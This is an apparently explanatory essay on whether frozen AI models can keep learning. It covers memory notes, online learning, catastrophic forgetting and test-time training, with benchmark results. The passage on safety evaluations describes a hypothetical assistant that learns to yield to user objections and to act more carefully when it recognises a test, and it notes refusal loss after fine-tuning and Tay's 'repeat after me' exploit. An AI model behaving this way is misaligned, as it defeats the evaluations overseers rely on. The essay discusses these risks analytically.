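Coding products give agents their most important notes without a search. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that the products' developers recommend keeping an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file with the code. It found that agents followed these files and tested their work more thoroughly, but did not perform significantly better. Longer procedures can go into the Agent Skills format, where each skill has a short description of when it applies and instructions that the agent opens only if the description fits. *Memory-Skill Isomorphism* (2026), citing Claude Code's documentation, gives Claude Code as an example of a product that keeps lasting instructions in memory and skill files.

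### Agents with and without a memory

Tablan and his co-authors tested their system on 97 tasks in which an agent serves a simulated bank customer. Every agent could search about 700 policy documents and tried each task four times. Without a memory, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of its attempts. When it was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded, and wrote notes from that, it reached 10.3%. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, it reached 17.0%. With the same corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 39.7%.

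The improvement clearly came from the notes. On the first attempt, with the store still nearly empty, agents with a memory did about as well as those without. By the fourth, Claude Sonnet 5 had gone from 26 solved tasks to 48. But Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition only once. The agents also repeated the same tasks on each attempt. Late in the first round, the store already held lessons from most of the other tasks, but these didn't detectably help with new ones. The experiment therefore shows that a frozen model can learn not to repeat a mistake, but not that it gets better at banking in general. Even that limited learning doesn't always happen, since Mistral Large still failed 74 of the 97 tasks on its fourth attempt, although it had been able to take notes on the correct actions after every earlier failure.

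In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested whether lessons carry over from one task to another. Their agents worked through a stream of different tasks with no outside feedback. A model judged whether each attempt had succeeded (it was right 72.7% of the time on one set of tasks), and the agent took notes from both failures and successes. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the notes raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8% and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%, and both models needed fewer steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 54.0% to 57.4%.

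A year later Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, found no such gain on SWE-bench Verified. They gave GPT-6 Luna all 500 tasks in a fixed order, with three memory systems in four setups, and ran each setup four times. The agent solved 73.0% of the tasks without a memory system and between 72.7% and 73.4% with one. The cheapest setup, which used a fixed library of lessons from public bug reports instead of the agent's own notes, raised the cost per task by 8.8%. The most expensive raised it by 293%, from less than half a cent to almost two cents.

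A second model then read the records to find out how the agent had used the notes. Most notes were irrelevant to the task, and the agent did not use 51% to 80% of the relevant ones, depending on the system. Of the 714 cases in which it did act on a note, 421 helped, 16 did harm, and the rest made no difference or were unclear. But at most about 7% of the attempts had a helpful note, too few to change the overall result.

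The two coding results are closer than they look. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, four identical runs without a memory scored from 71.8% to 75.0%, so part of the 3.4-point gain that Ouyang and colleagues measured could be chance. The models and memory systems also differed. A stronger model has less to gain from general advice, which can even make it perform worse. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026), an agent that had solved every easy task in one set solved only 94.4% of them after it received tips from its own earlier work.

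The difference between banking and coding probably matters more. The models had not been trained on the bank's rules, and an agent that had failed to find the rule it needed could look it up in its notes the next time. A coding agent can read the program it has to fix, which was Amodei's point about codebases.

### The notebook comparison

Defenders of external memory point out that people use it too. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to know. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while other people would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory, provided he always has it with him, routinely consults it and trusts what it says. Hospitals also keep knowledge in written treatment protocols, which outlast the doctors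 who wrote them.

The comparison supports the idea that knowledge can last outside a brain or a network. But the agents in the coding experiment would not meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions, since they ignored more than half of the relevant notes the software showed them. Like H.M., Otto could rely on what he had learned before his memory failed.

In some ways notes are better than changed weights. People can read, correct and delete notes, and can give them to a different model, whereas a weight change fits only one network. Tablan and his co-authors gave each of their two models the other's notes. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of its attempts with Claude Sonnet 5's notes, compared with 17.0% while it was building up its own. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved, from 24.8% to 31.4%, with notes from Mistral Large, a much weaker model. But a note's effect isn't obvious just from reading it.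 When Piao and colleagues had a model judge skills by their text alone, its rankings of finished skills matched the test results in 86% of pairs, but it predicted the effects of single edits poorly.

Critics object that a note can state a rule without giving anyone the skill to follow it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi's example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into a curve, and for a given lean the curve must be sharper at lower speeds, in inverse proportion to the square of the speed. Most people who can ride have never heard this rule.

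In *Externalise the Memory*, Tu (2026) tested notes on a physical task, in which a model had to bring a simulated robot hand to within 5 centimetres of a cube. The model wrote a lesson after each attempt, and before each new attempt it received lessons from similar situations, with pictures of those situations. Tu also trained copies of the model on the attempts it had made with these lessons. Without notes, a copy whose training examples included the gist of the lessons succeeded in 26 of 100 trials, and a copy trained only on the movements succeeded in 25. A third copy succeeded in 15 trials without notes and 49 with them, and the original model succeeded in 48 with notes.

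According to Tu, the trained copies had learned the average correction and applied it everywhere, whereas the notes let the model choose a correction to suit the position of the cube. Tu acknowledges that the comparison between the trained copies was too small to rule out a useful effect of training. On a harder task the notes added only 6 points, which could be chance. *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights* (2026) reports that some other comparisons have favored notes and others have favored weight changes. It suggests dividing experience between the two. For example, an agent that uses a weather app would learn the position of the search field in its weights, because almost every task requires it, and keep a note about the button that saves a city, which matters on only one screen.

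The robot experiment doesn't answer Polanyi, because the model only chose where the hand should go, and conventional control software moved the arm. The notes improved the model's aim but not the arm's movements. Stored code comes closer to a skill. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), agents in a Minecraft-like world wrote procedures and reused them later. Without procedures that used visual input, no agent got past the sixteenth milestone to fight the more dangerous monsters.

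### A client and a saxophone

Notes work well for a preference that a client has stated outright, but most preferences have to be inferred from what people say and do. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven memory systems with a plain search of the original conversations on PersonaMem-v2, a test of this kind of inference. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 28.5% with no history, 48.4% with plain search, and between 38.2% and 45.9% with the memory systems, which first turn the conversations into notes or other records. He, Zhoubian and colleagues found that this processing loses some facts, scatters others over several entries, or rewords them so that a later search no longer finds them.

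The model scored 69.7% when given exactly the passages that mattered. Better search could therefore recover about 21 points over the best result, but the model lost the remaining 30 because it didn't draw the right conclusion from evidence it already had. A human assistant who had worked for the same client for ten years would presumably have become better at drawing such conclusions. A frozen model would have far more notes by the tenth year than it could read at once, but on its own it would be no better at judging which ones matter. It could write down advice on how to choose, but it would then need to find that advice as well. This is the most serious objection to notes as a complete substitute for learning in the weights, and none of these studies ran long enough to test it.

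Written advice does less for a saxophonist. Patel's next student can learn what to listen for from a note such as "the high notes go flat when I relax my lips", but she still has to find the right pressure by playing. A robot with a frozen model could do better by keeping a table with a lip pressure for each musical note. After every attempt, it could compare the pitch it hears with the target pitch and correct the entry a little. Because the table would last, the robot would improve with practice.

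However, a table of thousands of numbers that a program adjusts to reduce an error is hard to distinguish from a small network's weights. A defender of premise 2 could say that the robot did change its weights and just keeps them in a separate file. That would save the premise, but the premise would no longer count against frozen language models, because any of them could be connected to such a file.

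## Why developers freeze the weights, and whether gradient descent requires it

The robot that corrects its table of lip pressures after every note does something close to gradient descent while in use. According to Premise 3, gradient-trained systems do not, or cannot, usefully change their weights while in use. "Cannot" would be true only if gradient descent itself, or something that always comes with it, prevented useful changes.

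The update rule does not require a separate training phase. A program needs only the current weight, an example and a step size to take a step. After its first step on the pair (3, 9), the one-weight network had a weight of 2.45. Suppose people use it for a while and then the pair (1, 3) comes in. The network predicts 2.45, the error is −0.55, and with the same step size of 0.05 the weight rises to 2.4775. The program can then discard the pair and wait for the next one. Researchers call this online learning. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published a rule of this kind in 1960, and engineers use it to cancel echoes on phone calls, with a filter that adjusts its weights throughout the call.

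### Networks that learn from a stream

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. It used temporal-difference learning, the method that matches the dopamine recordings. The network estimates the outcome from each position, and after every move the program compares the new estimate with the previous one and changes the weights:

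Δ*w* = *α* · (*Y*(next) − *Y*(now)) · Σ *λ*^(age) · ∇*Y*(position)

Here *Y* is the estimate and *α* is the step size. The sum covers every position in the game so far, and *λ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes older positions count less. Suppose the estimated chance of winning rises from 0.50 to 0.60 on the second move, *α* is 0.1 and *λ* is 0.5. If a weight's gradient is 0.2 for the current position and 0.3 for the one before, the weight rises by 0.1 · 0.1 · (0.2 + 0.5 · 0.3) = 0.0035. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate.

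TD-Gammon started with random weights, and its first games could last thousands of moves, while games between people last 50 or 60. After a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed pieces and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board position played about as well as Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Later versions were also given some hand-designed features, and one of them lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Experts changed how they play several opening rolls because of its analysis.

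Tesauro calls this "extensive off-line training", since the network learned through self-play before it played human opponents. TD-Gammon therefore shows that gradient descent can work on a stream of experience that changes as the learner improves, but not that it can work while the system is in use. Backgammon also made learning easier, because the dice exposed the network to varied positions, even random play eventually finished a game, and Tesauro could simulate as many games as he wanted.

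Monolith, a recommendation system from ByteDance, trains first on stored data and then keeps learning from live data after release (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022, *Monolith*). Most of its weights are embeddings, rows of numbers that each represent one user or one item, such as a video. When someone clicks on a recommendation or ignores it, the system matches that action with the information used to make the recommendation, and a training copy of the model takes a gradient step. About once a minute, the system sends the changed embeddings to the copy that serves users. It sends the remaining weights once a day because they change more slowly. The models take up several terabytes, but an update of 100,000 embeddings is only about 400 megabytes.

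Liu and colleagues measured the benefit by how often a model ranks a clicked item above an unclicked one. On a public set of advertising data, a model that received new weights every 30 minutes ranked 79.80% of such pairs correctly, compared with 79.66% for one updated every five hours and 79.43% for one that stopped after its initial training. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continued training improved the same measure by 14% to 18% on each of seven days. The researchers don't explain why the live gain was so much larger, but both tests favour continued learning. A delay of one minute makes very little difference to users, even if a sceptic could call this fast retraining, as with Cursor Tab.

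Monolith has a narrow task, and its users grade almost every prediction by clicking or not clicking. Everyone can share one model because one person's clicks help predict another's. Forgetting even helps, and Monolith deletes the embeddings of inactive users and old videos after a set time. An assistant does many different tasks and gets much less feedback. The user with the April financial year gave it one sentence of feedback, and many people who receive a wrong total don't notice.

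### How a new task damages an old one

A network with two weights can show how learning from a stream goes wrong. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the target is 2, and training has found the weights (1, 1), which give 2. Training then switches to task B, where the input is (1, 0) and the target is 0. The network at first outputs 1. The gradient for each weight is the error times that weight's input, so *w*₂, whose input is 0, doesn't change. Repeated steps on task B reduce *w*₁ to 0, leaving the weights at (0, 1). The network now gets B right, but its output for A has fallen from 2 to 1.

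The network could solve both tasks, since the weights (0, 2) work for each. Gradient descent on B alone can't find these weights because B's loss doesn't depend on *w*₂. If the program instead alternates between the tasks, with a step size of 0.5, a step on B takes the weights from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1), and a step on A then takes them to (0.75, 1.25). The next two steps lead to (0.56, 1.44), and after ten rounds the weights are about (0.06, 1.94). The update rule is the same as before, and the only difference is that the program keeps training on examples of A.

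The damage a new task does depends on how much it overlaps with the old one. If B's input had been (1, −1) and its target 1, training on B alone would have led to (1.5, 0.5), and the answer for A would still be 2. Monolith's design benefits from low overlap, because a click mainly changes the embeddings of one user and one item.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to the problem in 1989. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, summarises one of their experiments. They trained a network on 17 sums in which one of the numbers was 1. Once it got them all right, they trained it on 17 sums involving 2. Within five rounds of the new sums, its score on the old ones had dropped to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth it was zero. People forget far more gradually when they learn new word pairs that conflict with old ones.

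But French also reports that some networks that seemed to have lost everything could relearn it very quickly, so part of the old knowledge was still in the weights. In subjects with regular patterns, a network first trained on a broad random sample suffered no catastrophic interference afterwards, because the new examples resembled the old ones. A language model's pretraining data is an enormous sample of this kind, so there was some reason to expect the model to forget less than McCloskey and Cohen's network.

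Recent measurements partly confirm this. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 language models before and after further training. They counted the questions each model had answered correctly before but got wrong afterwards, and subtracted the number they would expect from lucky guesses. An average score would hide such losses, because a model that forgets one president and learns another scores the same as before. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, far less than research on continual learning had led them to expect, though losses were higher on culture and general knowledge. Some of the losses may not be real forgetting. For example, a model with extra training on code might answer a question correctly and then carry on writing code, which makes the answer hard to extract.

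*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) found larger losses by testing more than knowledge. The researchers further trained seven models, with up to 80 billion weights, on legal or medical material. Fine-tuning on example answers lowered scores by an average of 12.66% relative to the original models. Under matched conditions, training the models to prefer the better of two answers lowered scores by only 2.71%. After training on legal material, the 80-billion-weight model did slightly better on a standard knowledge test but 16.4% worse on tests in several languages. The average also includes changes that some users would welcome, such as shorter answers.

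Transformer reports some evidence that larger models forget more. Harmon and colleagues generally found that they forget less, and Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size. The evidence doesn't support predicting that forgetting will either disappear or get worse as models grow.

Both experiments also tested learning during use under fairly favourable conditions, since experts chose the training material and training then stopped. Thede and colleagues fine-tuned on 60,000 examples. An assistant that learned from its users for a year would take many more training steps on much messier data. Two common ways of limiting forgetting, using small adapters and merging the new weights with the old ones, worked only by also reducing what the model learned.

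### The price of a personal copy

Suppose an assistant has a trillion weights and stores each in two bytes. One copy takes 2 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 15 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Information about one user's financial year doesn't belong in weights that everyone shares, but if each of a million users had a full copy, the company would have to store 2 million terabytes.

Giving each user a personal copy of the weights would also lose most of the efficiency of running one model for many people. To produce a token, a chip has to read weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. When users share a model, the chip can read a weight once and use it for dozens of them at the same time, but with personal copies it has to read a different set of weights for each user.

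An adapter avoids most of this. In the popular method called low-rank adaptation, the original weights stay fixed and training produces a small correction to them. For a table of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, a full correction would have 100 million numbers. The adapter builds its correction by multiplying two thin tables, for example one of 10,000 by 8 and one of 8 by 10,000, which together hold only 160,000 numbers, or 0.16% as many. If the whole model shrank in the same proportion, the storage for a million users would be:

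| Arrangement | Weights of each user's own | Total storage |
|---|---|---|
| One shared copy | none | 2 terabytes |
| Shared copy and personal adapters | 1.6 billion | about 3,200 terabytes |
| Full personal copies | 1 trillion | 2,000,000 terabytes |

Such an adapter takes up 3.2 gigabytes, more than the short iPhone video to which Transformer compares one, but adapters can be much smaller if the model is smaller or they cover only part of it. The company can keep running the shared weights for many users at once and compute each user's correction separately. But 3.2 gigabytes is a lot of storage for the fact that a financial year starts in April, which a written note can record in less than a hundred bytes.

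Training needs more memory than inference. The gradient of a weight depends on that weight's input, so a program has to keep the inputs to every layer until it uses them in the backward pass, which works back from the loss to compute the gradients. During inference it can discard most of them as soon as the next layer has used them. Developers also usually train with an optimizer that stores two running averages for each weight, of its recent gradients and of their squares. In a common setup, the weight, its gradient, a more precise copy of the weight and the two averages take 16 bytes, eight times as much as the weight alone. For a trillion weights that is 16 terabytes, before counting the layer inputs. The backward pass also takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

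With an adapter, only the 1.6 billion new weights need 16 bytes each, or about 26 gigabytes in total. The program still has to keep layer inputs and carry the error back through the shared weights, so learning from a conversation takes considerably more memory and computation than just having it. But this is no reason to stop updating a shared model, because a company can train one copy on separate machines and send out the results, as ByteDance does.

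### Testing a model that keeps changing

Freezing the weights also makes a model easier to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. If a government institute tests whether a model can help with biological weapons, its findings apply to the model people will use, because the weights stay the same until the next version.

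The essay then describes how a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, could become less safe by learning from its users after it passes its tests, even if nobody attacks it. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting those vulnerabilities. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have a good reason. If CodeBot learns from whatever satisfies people, it will gradually learn to give in to objections. It could also learn to recognise the style of a safety test and be more careful during tests than at other times.

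CodeBot is a thought experiment, but Thede and colleagues measured a similar effect. After preference training meant to adapt them to legal work, Llama models scored 7.1% lower on refusing unsafe requests. A model's refusals depend on weights that also serve other purposes, so training for one of those purposes can weaken the refusals.

Developers could test a model continuously as it learns, but the Oxford essay objects that the model would also learn from the tests, possibly how to pass them rather than how to be safe. Testers can avoid this by copying the weights and testing the copy with learning switched off. Keeping up with the changes is harder. If a model changes every two hours, as Cursor Tab can, it will have changed more than 80 times by the end of a week-long test. If every user has an adapter, a service with a million users has a million models to test. The essay suggests limiting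 how far a model may drift before it is retested, and keeping detailed records of what it has learned. It also proposes separating the parts responsible for safe behaviour from the parts that learn, but acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

If a model learns something harmful, a developer can restore an earlier snapshot of its weights, but this also removes every useful lesson the model learned afterward. If the harmful lesson is in a note instead, someone can delete just that note.

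However, if an assistant can write notes, testing it with fixed weights covers less of its later behaviour than it seems to. If an agent adds an instruction to its skill file to create an unnecessary summary every time, its behaviour changes after release without any change to its weights. Testers therefore already face a milder version of the problem, which freezing the weights does not solve.

### What Tay learned

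People who warn against learning from users often mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day it had denied the Holocaust and insulted a female game developer, and Microsoft took it offline. It is uncertain whether Tay's weights changed at all, so Tay may not be an example of bad teaching through weight updates, even though the usual account is that trolls taught it to be racist.

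Microsoft encouraged the usual account when it said of Tay, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted by Ingram 2016 in *Fortune*). It later blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", according to the BBC's *Tay*. But much of the attack didn't require learning. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, reported that Tay would repeat any words that followed the phrase "repeat after me", which a program can do by copying text from its input. Walker also wrote that Microsoft had programmed Tay to learn from its interactions, but we can't tell from this whether Tay updated weights, saved phrases or did something else.

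Some of Tay's offensive tweets were not repetitions that users had requested. A news report preserved by the AI Incident Database quotes a hostile remark about Caitlyn Jenner that nobody had asked Tay to repeat, and another reply calling her a hero. Smerity points out in *TayAndYou* that many of the replies that got the most attention were almost exact copies of older tweets, including one from a month before, so they probably came from Tay's training data. If that data contained both kinds of opinion about Jenner, Tay could produce either without learning anything from its users. Smerity thinks Tay may have done no online learning. This is an inference, because Microsoft had published no details of the model, but the copied tweets are good evidence for part of it.

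Tay is therefore weak evidence that changing weights in use is dangerous. It is better evidence that Microsoft had not filtered the training data properly and had given strangers an easy way to make the chatbot say what they wanted. Frozen weights would have prevented neither mistake. It is still reasonable to worry about users teaching a system badly, because a system that updates its weights from conversations lets hostile users affect what it says to everyone else.

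### Limits and choices

Gradient descent does not require developers to freeze the weights. A developer could train its assistant's shared weights every night on the day's conversations, mixed with older material to limit forgetting, then test the new version automatically and release it in the morning. Cursor already does something similar for code completion. Releasing a new version every few months instead is a choice about money and risk, and it may well be a sensible one, particularly for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

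Whether a model learns from each user is also partly the company's choice. A trillion-weight copy for every user is too expensive now, but an adapter for each paying customer may be affordable, and the company could choose to do the extra testing.

No reliable method lets a large model learn from one person's experience, in the order it happens, and build up new skills for years without damaging old ones. Forgetting is a technical limit of the usual training methods, and spending more on storage or tests does not remove it. But this does not show that gradient descent can never overcome forgetting, which the strong conclusion requires. In the two-weight network, weights that solved both tasks existed from the start, and gradient descent found them when task A stayed in the training data.

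## Updating weights while answering

Test-time training changes a model's weights during a request, whereas Cursor Tab and Monolith change them between requests. A program makes training examples from the input, takes one or more gradient steps on them, and computes the answer with the new weights. It then either keeps the new weights or restores the old ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes this method from ordinary training because the updates happen without a separate training phase and depend on the current query or session.

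The user normally hasn't supplied the right answer, so the model needs another source of feedback. In a long document, the model can predict each word from the words before it and check the prediction against the actual word. A puzzle may come with a few solved examples. If the task is to write a fast program, software can time how long it takes to run. Researchers have built quite different systems around each of these sources.

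### Learning a document while reading it

Some models have fast weights, a small set of weights that change while the model reads. They serve as a memory for the keys and values that attention also uses. The KV cache stores every pair separately, but fast weights store all the pairs in the same table of numbers. Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, give a common rule for writing a pair into the table:

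*W* ← *W* + *η*(*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ

*k* is the key, *v* is the value to store, and *Wk* is the value the memory currently returns for that key. The rule is a gradient step on half the squared error between *v* and *Wk*.

For example, a memory might have two weights, (1, 0), and use the key (1, 0) for the first month of the company's financial year. A read multiplies each weight by the matching number in the key and adds the results, so it returns 1, for January. The user then says that the year starts in April, month 4. The error is 3, so with a step size of 1 the weights become (4, 0) and the next read returns 4.

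Later the user mentions that the annual report is due in February. The key for this fact is (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the first key, and the value is 2. The memory predicts 0.6 · 4 = 2.4, so the error is −0.4 and the weights become (3.76, −0.32). Reading with the new key now returns 2, but reading with the first key returns 3.76 instead of 4. In a real model, keys belong to tokens and have thousands of numbers, so two of them usually overlap less, but the memory also has to hold far more of them.

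Whether such steps help depends on the weights they start from. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, therefore train a network in advance for the updates it will make later. As the network reads, it predicts each token, and the loss ℓ on that prediction changes the fast weights:

*W*(*t*) = *W*(*t* − 1) − *η* · ∇ℓ(*t*), with the gradient taken at *W*(*t* − 1)

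The weight update made while answering is called the inner update. Before release, an outer round of training adjusts the starting weights *W*(0) to lower the average loss ℓ(*t*) over whole documents. Each prediction uses the weights as they stand at that point in the text. The outer gradient has to pass through the inner updates, so the program computes gradients of gradients.

A network with one weight shows what the outer training changes. Suppose half of all documents pair the input 1 with the target 0, and the other half pair the input 2 with the target 6. The ideal weight is 0 for the first type of document and 3 for the second. If the weight has to stay fixed, the best compromise is 2.4. If the network instead takes one step of size 0.2 on a document's pair before predicting the same pair again, the best starting weight is 0.6. The step moves the weight to 0.48 in the first type of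 document and to 2.52 in the second, where the larger input produces a larger gradient. The average loss after the step is less than a third of what it would be if the network started at 2.4, although 0.6 is much worse for a network that never updates.

In the full method, TTT-E2E, attention covers only about the last 8,000 tokens, and the network updates its fast weights about once every thousand tokens. These weights are in the last quarter of the network's layers, alongside extra fixed weights that protect what the network learned in pretraining. The largest models had 3 billion weights. At context lengths up to 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same size that could attend to the whole context, and it processed 128,000 tokens 2.7 times faster. Two other designs with compact memories, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, fell behind the full transformer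 as the context grew.

Most of the advantage over the full transformer came from early tokens. Some of it was present before the first inner step, so that part came from the outer training rather than from anything the model learned while reading. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can concentrate on the text immediately ahead because later updates will adapt them to the rest.

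TTT-E2E was very bad at recalling details. When the researchers hid a number in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text, the full transformer found it in 86% of trials and TTT-E2E in 5%, the same as a model with the short attention window and no fast weights. The method compresses what it reads and drops what looks irrelevant, so it could easily drop a single sentence about April followed by a long discussion of something else. Training was also 3.4 times slower at a context of 8,000 tokens, the length the researchers used for most of the training.

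### Adding fast weights to an existing model

*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses some of a released model's existing weights as fast weights, so developers don't have to pretrain a new model. The researchers are from Peking University and ByteDance, which also built Monolith. The fast weights are the last weight matrix of the small network that follows attention in selected layers. The method updates them after every chunk of 512 to 1,024 tokens, using targets that include information about upcoming tokens.

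The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, on about 35 billion more tokens with the method, and trained a second copy the same way without it. They tested both on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding planted facts in long texts. The version with fast weights scored 78.7% against 74.3% at 64,000 tokens, 77.0% against 74.8% at 128,000, and 43.9% against 41.7% at 256,000. It did slightly worse at 4,000. The advantage was largest at 64,000 tokens and half as large at the two longer lengths, although Feng and colleagues describe it as widening with length. The gains at 64,000 tokens were 2.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.7 points for Qwen3-14B.

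Two months later Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, got much less out of the same method. Their own version, TTT-NTP, stores a different target, the internal state that the model computes at the next position. They trained four models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on long documents and averaged their RULER scores over contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens:

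| Model | As released | Further training only | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 70.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 71.4 |

In-Place TTT scored below all four released models. Further training alone had already lowered the scores of three of the four, so fast weights can't explain the whole drop. But In-Place TTT also failed to beat further training alone on three of the four, which contradicts Feng and colleagues' result. The amount of training may explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B was trained on 2 billion tokens in this test and about 35 billion in theirs.

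TTT-NTP also had a better way of writing to memory at test time. In-Place TTT adds the new value to the table without first subtracting what the key already returns. In the two-weight memory, that would have turned 1 into 5 instead of 4, and each repetition of the fact would have added another 4. Many small additions can work if the model has trained with them. When Ouyang, Cai and Hu wrote a whole prompt into memory at once this way, Llama's average fell from 55.8% to 12.6%. TTT-NTP instead solves a regression over up to 8,192 tokens of the prompt, which accounts for overlap between keys. The choice of target also seems to matter. In a separate comparison that used the same update rule, it made a difference of about five points or more at every length.

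On LongBench-v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about real documents, TTT-NTP raised Llama's score from 25.6% to 31.2% and Mistral's from 26.5% to 30.2%. On 215 questions, that is 12 and 8 more correct answers. Each question has four options, so both models started close to the 25% expected from guessing. These experiments show that updating weights during use can help small models with long texts, but the benefit is modest and depends a good deal on how the updating is done.

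Most of the network stays fixed while the model answers. Kim and Kothari separate the memory, which changes with every input, from the slow weights, which determine what the model writes to memory, how long it lasts and how the model reads it back. They trained the slow weights further on a text-based game, asking about a change, such as a key being moved from the pantry to the bedroom, only after at least 4,096 tokens and 16 other changes. On a test of reasoning over long texts, a model with 760 million weights scored 31.1% after this training, compared with 25.6% after training on the game text alone. A second model, with 1.3 billion weights, gained only 1.3 points, which could be chance. Each result comes from a single training run, and Kim and Kothari don't claim that the delay was responsible. After training, the model could store new facts but could no longer improve how it stored them.

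### Practising on a puzzle's own examples

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's original test, has a few solved examples and one grid to solve. In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues used each puzzle's examples as training data. Their program hid one solved example at a time and trained a small adapter to solve it from the others. It created more exercises by rotating or mirroring the grids. The program then used the adapter to answer the puzzle, and went back to the model's original weights before starting the next one.

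A model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of the public validation puzzles this way, up to six times as many as comparable models without the extra step. It reached 61.9%, about the average human score, when combined with a system that wrote programs to solve the puzzles. At the time, these results looked like good evidence for premise 2, because language models that relied on context alone did poorly on ARC.

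General-purpose models soon overtook it. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computation. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5%. Reasoning models initially scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from March 2025, but GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% on it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% in February 2026.

ARC Prize publishes what these runs cost and how much reasoning the testers allowed. The companies do not publish the models' size, their full training data or everything the service does during a request. Nobody has reported that any of these models updates its weights while answering a puzzle, but outsiders can't rule it out. OpenAI disclosed that it trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles. The comparison with Akyürek's much smaller model is therefore uneven in several ways, including the different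 sets of puzzles, but it suggests that a large model with a long chain of reasoning can do without the weight updates that a small one needed.

### Reinforcement learning on the problem itself

A model can still compare its own attempts when a question comes with neither an answer nor solved examples. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, has a model answer each test question many times and treats the most common answer as correct. Attempts that match it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. The paper reports that the trained model can do better than the majority votes it learned from.

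*CoRE* (2026) explains how a model can learn from a vote among its own answers, even when the vote is wrong. Wrong answers tend to scatter, so a wrong vote can still penalise other wrong answers. Suppose that out of ten attempts, four give the wrong answer 12, three give the correct answer 15, and the other three each give a different wrong answer. The vote picks 12, which rightly penalises the last three attempts but also penalises the three correct ones.

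When there are only two possible answers, nothing offsets a wrong majority vote. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, and the vote picks that answer. With the policy gradient rule and a step size of 1, an average update raises the share of wrong answers to about 66%, and the next to about 70%. Each update also makes the next vote more likely to pick the wrong answer again. The method is least reliable on hard questions, where a model most needs to learn. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that false majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

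Sampling more answers solves only part of the problem. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish votes that go wrong because the sample was small from those that go wrong because the model favours a wrong answer. A larger sample reduces the first error, but the second generally can't even be detected without outside information. *CoRE* also takes the model's confidence into account and gains up to 7.5 points over plain voting when the vote is close, but relying on confidence fails if the model is confidently wrong. *Tool Verification* brings in outside information by having an external tool check the answers.

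*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, TTT-Discover, that trains a model on a single problem whose solutions a program can score, such as making code for a graphics chip run faster. The method starts from the open model gpt-oss-120b and trains an adapter for 50 steps. At each step the model makes 512 attempts, many of which build on the best earlier ones. A run costs about $500.

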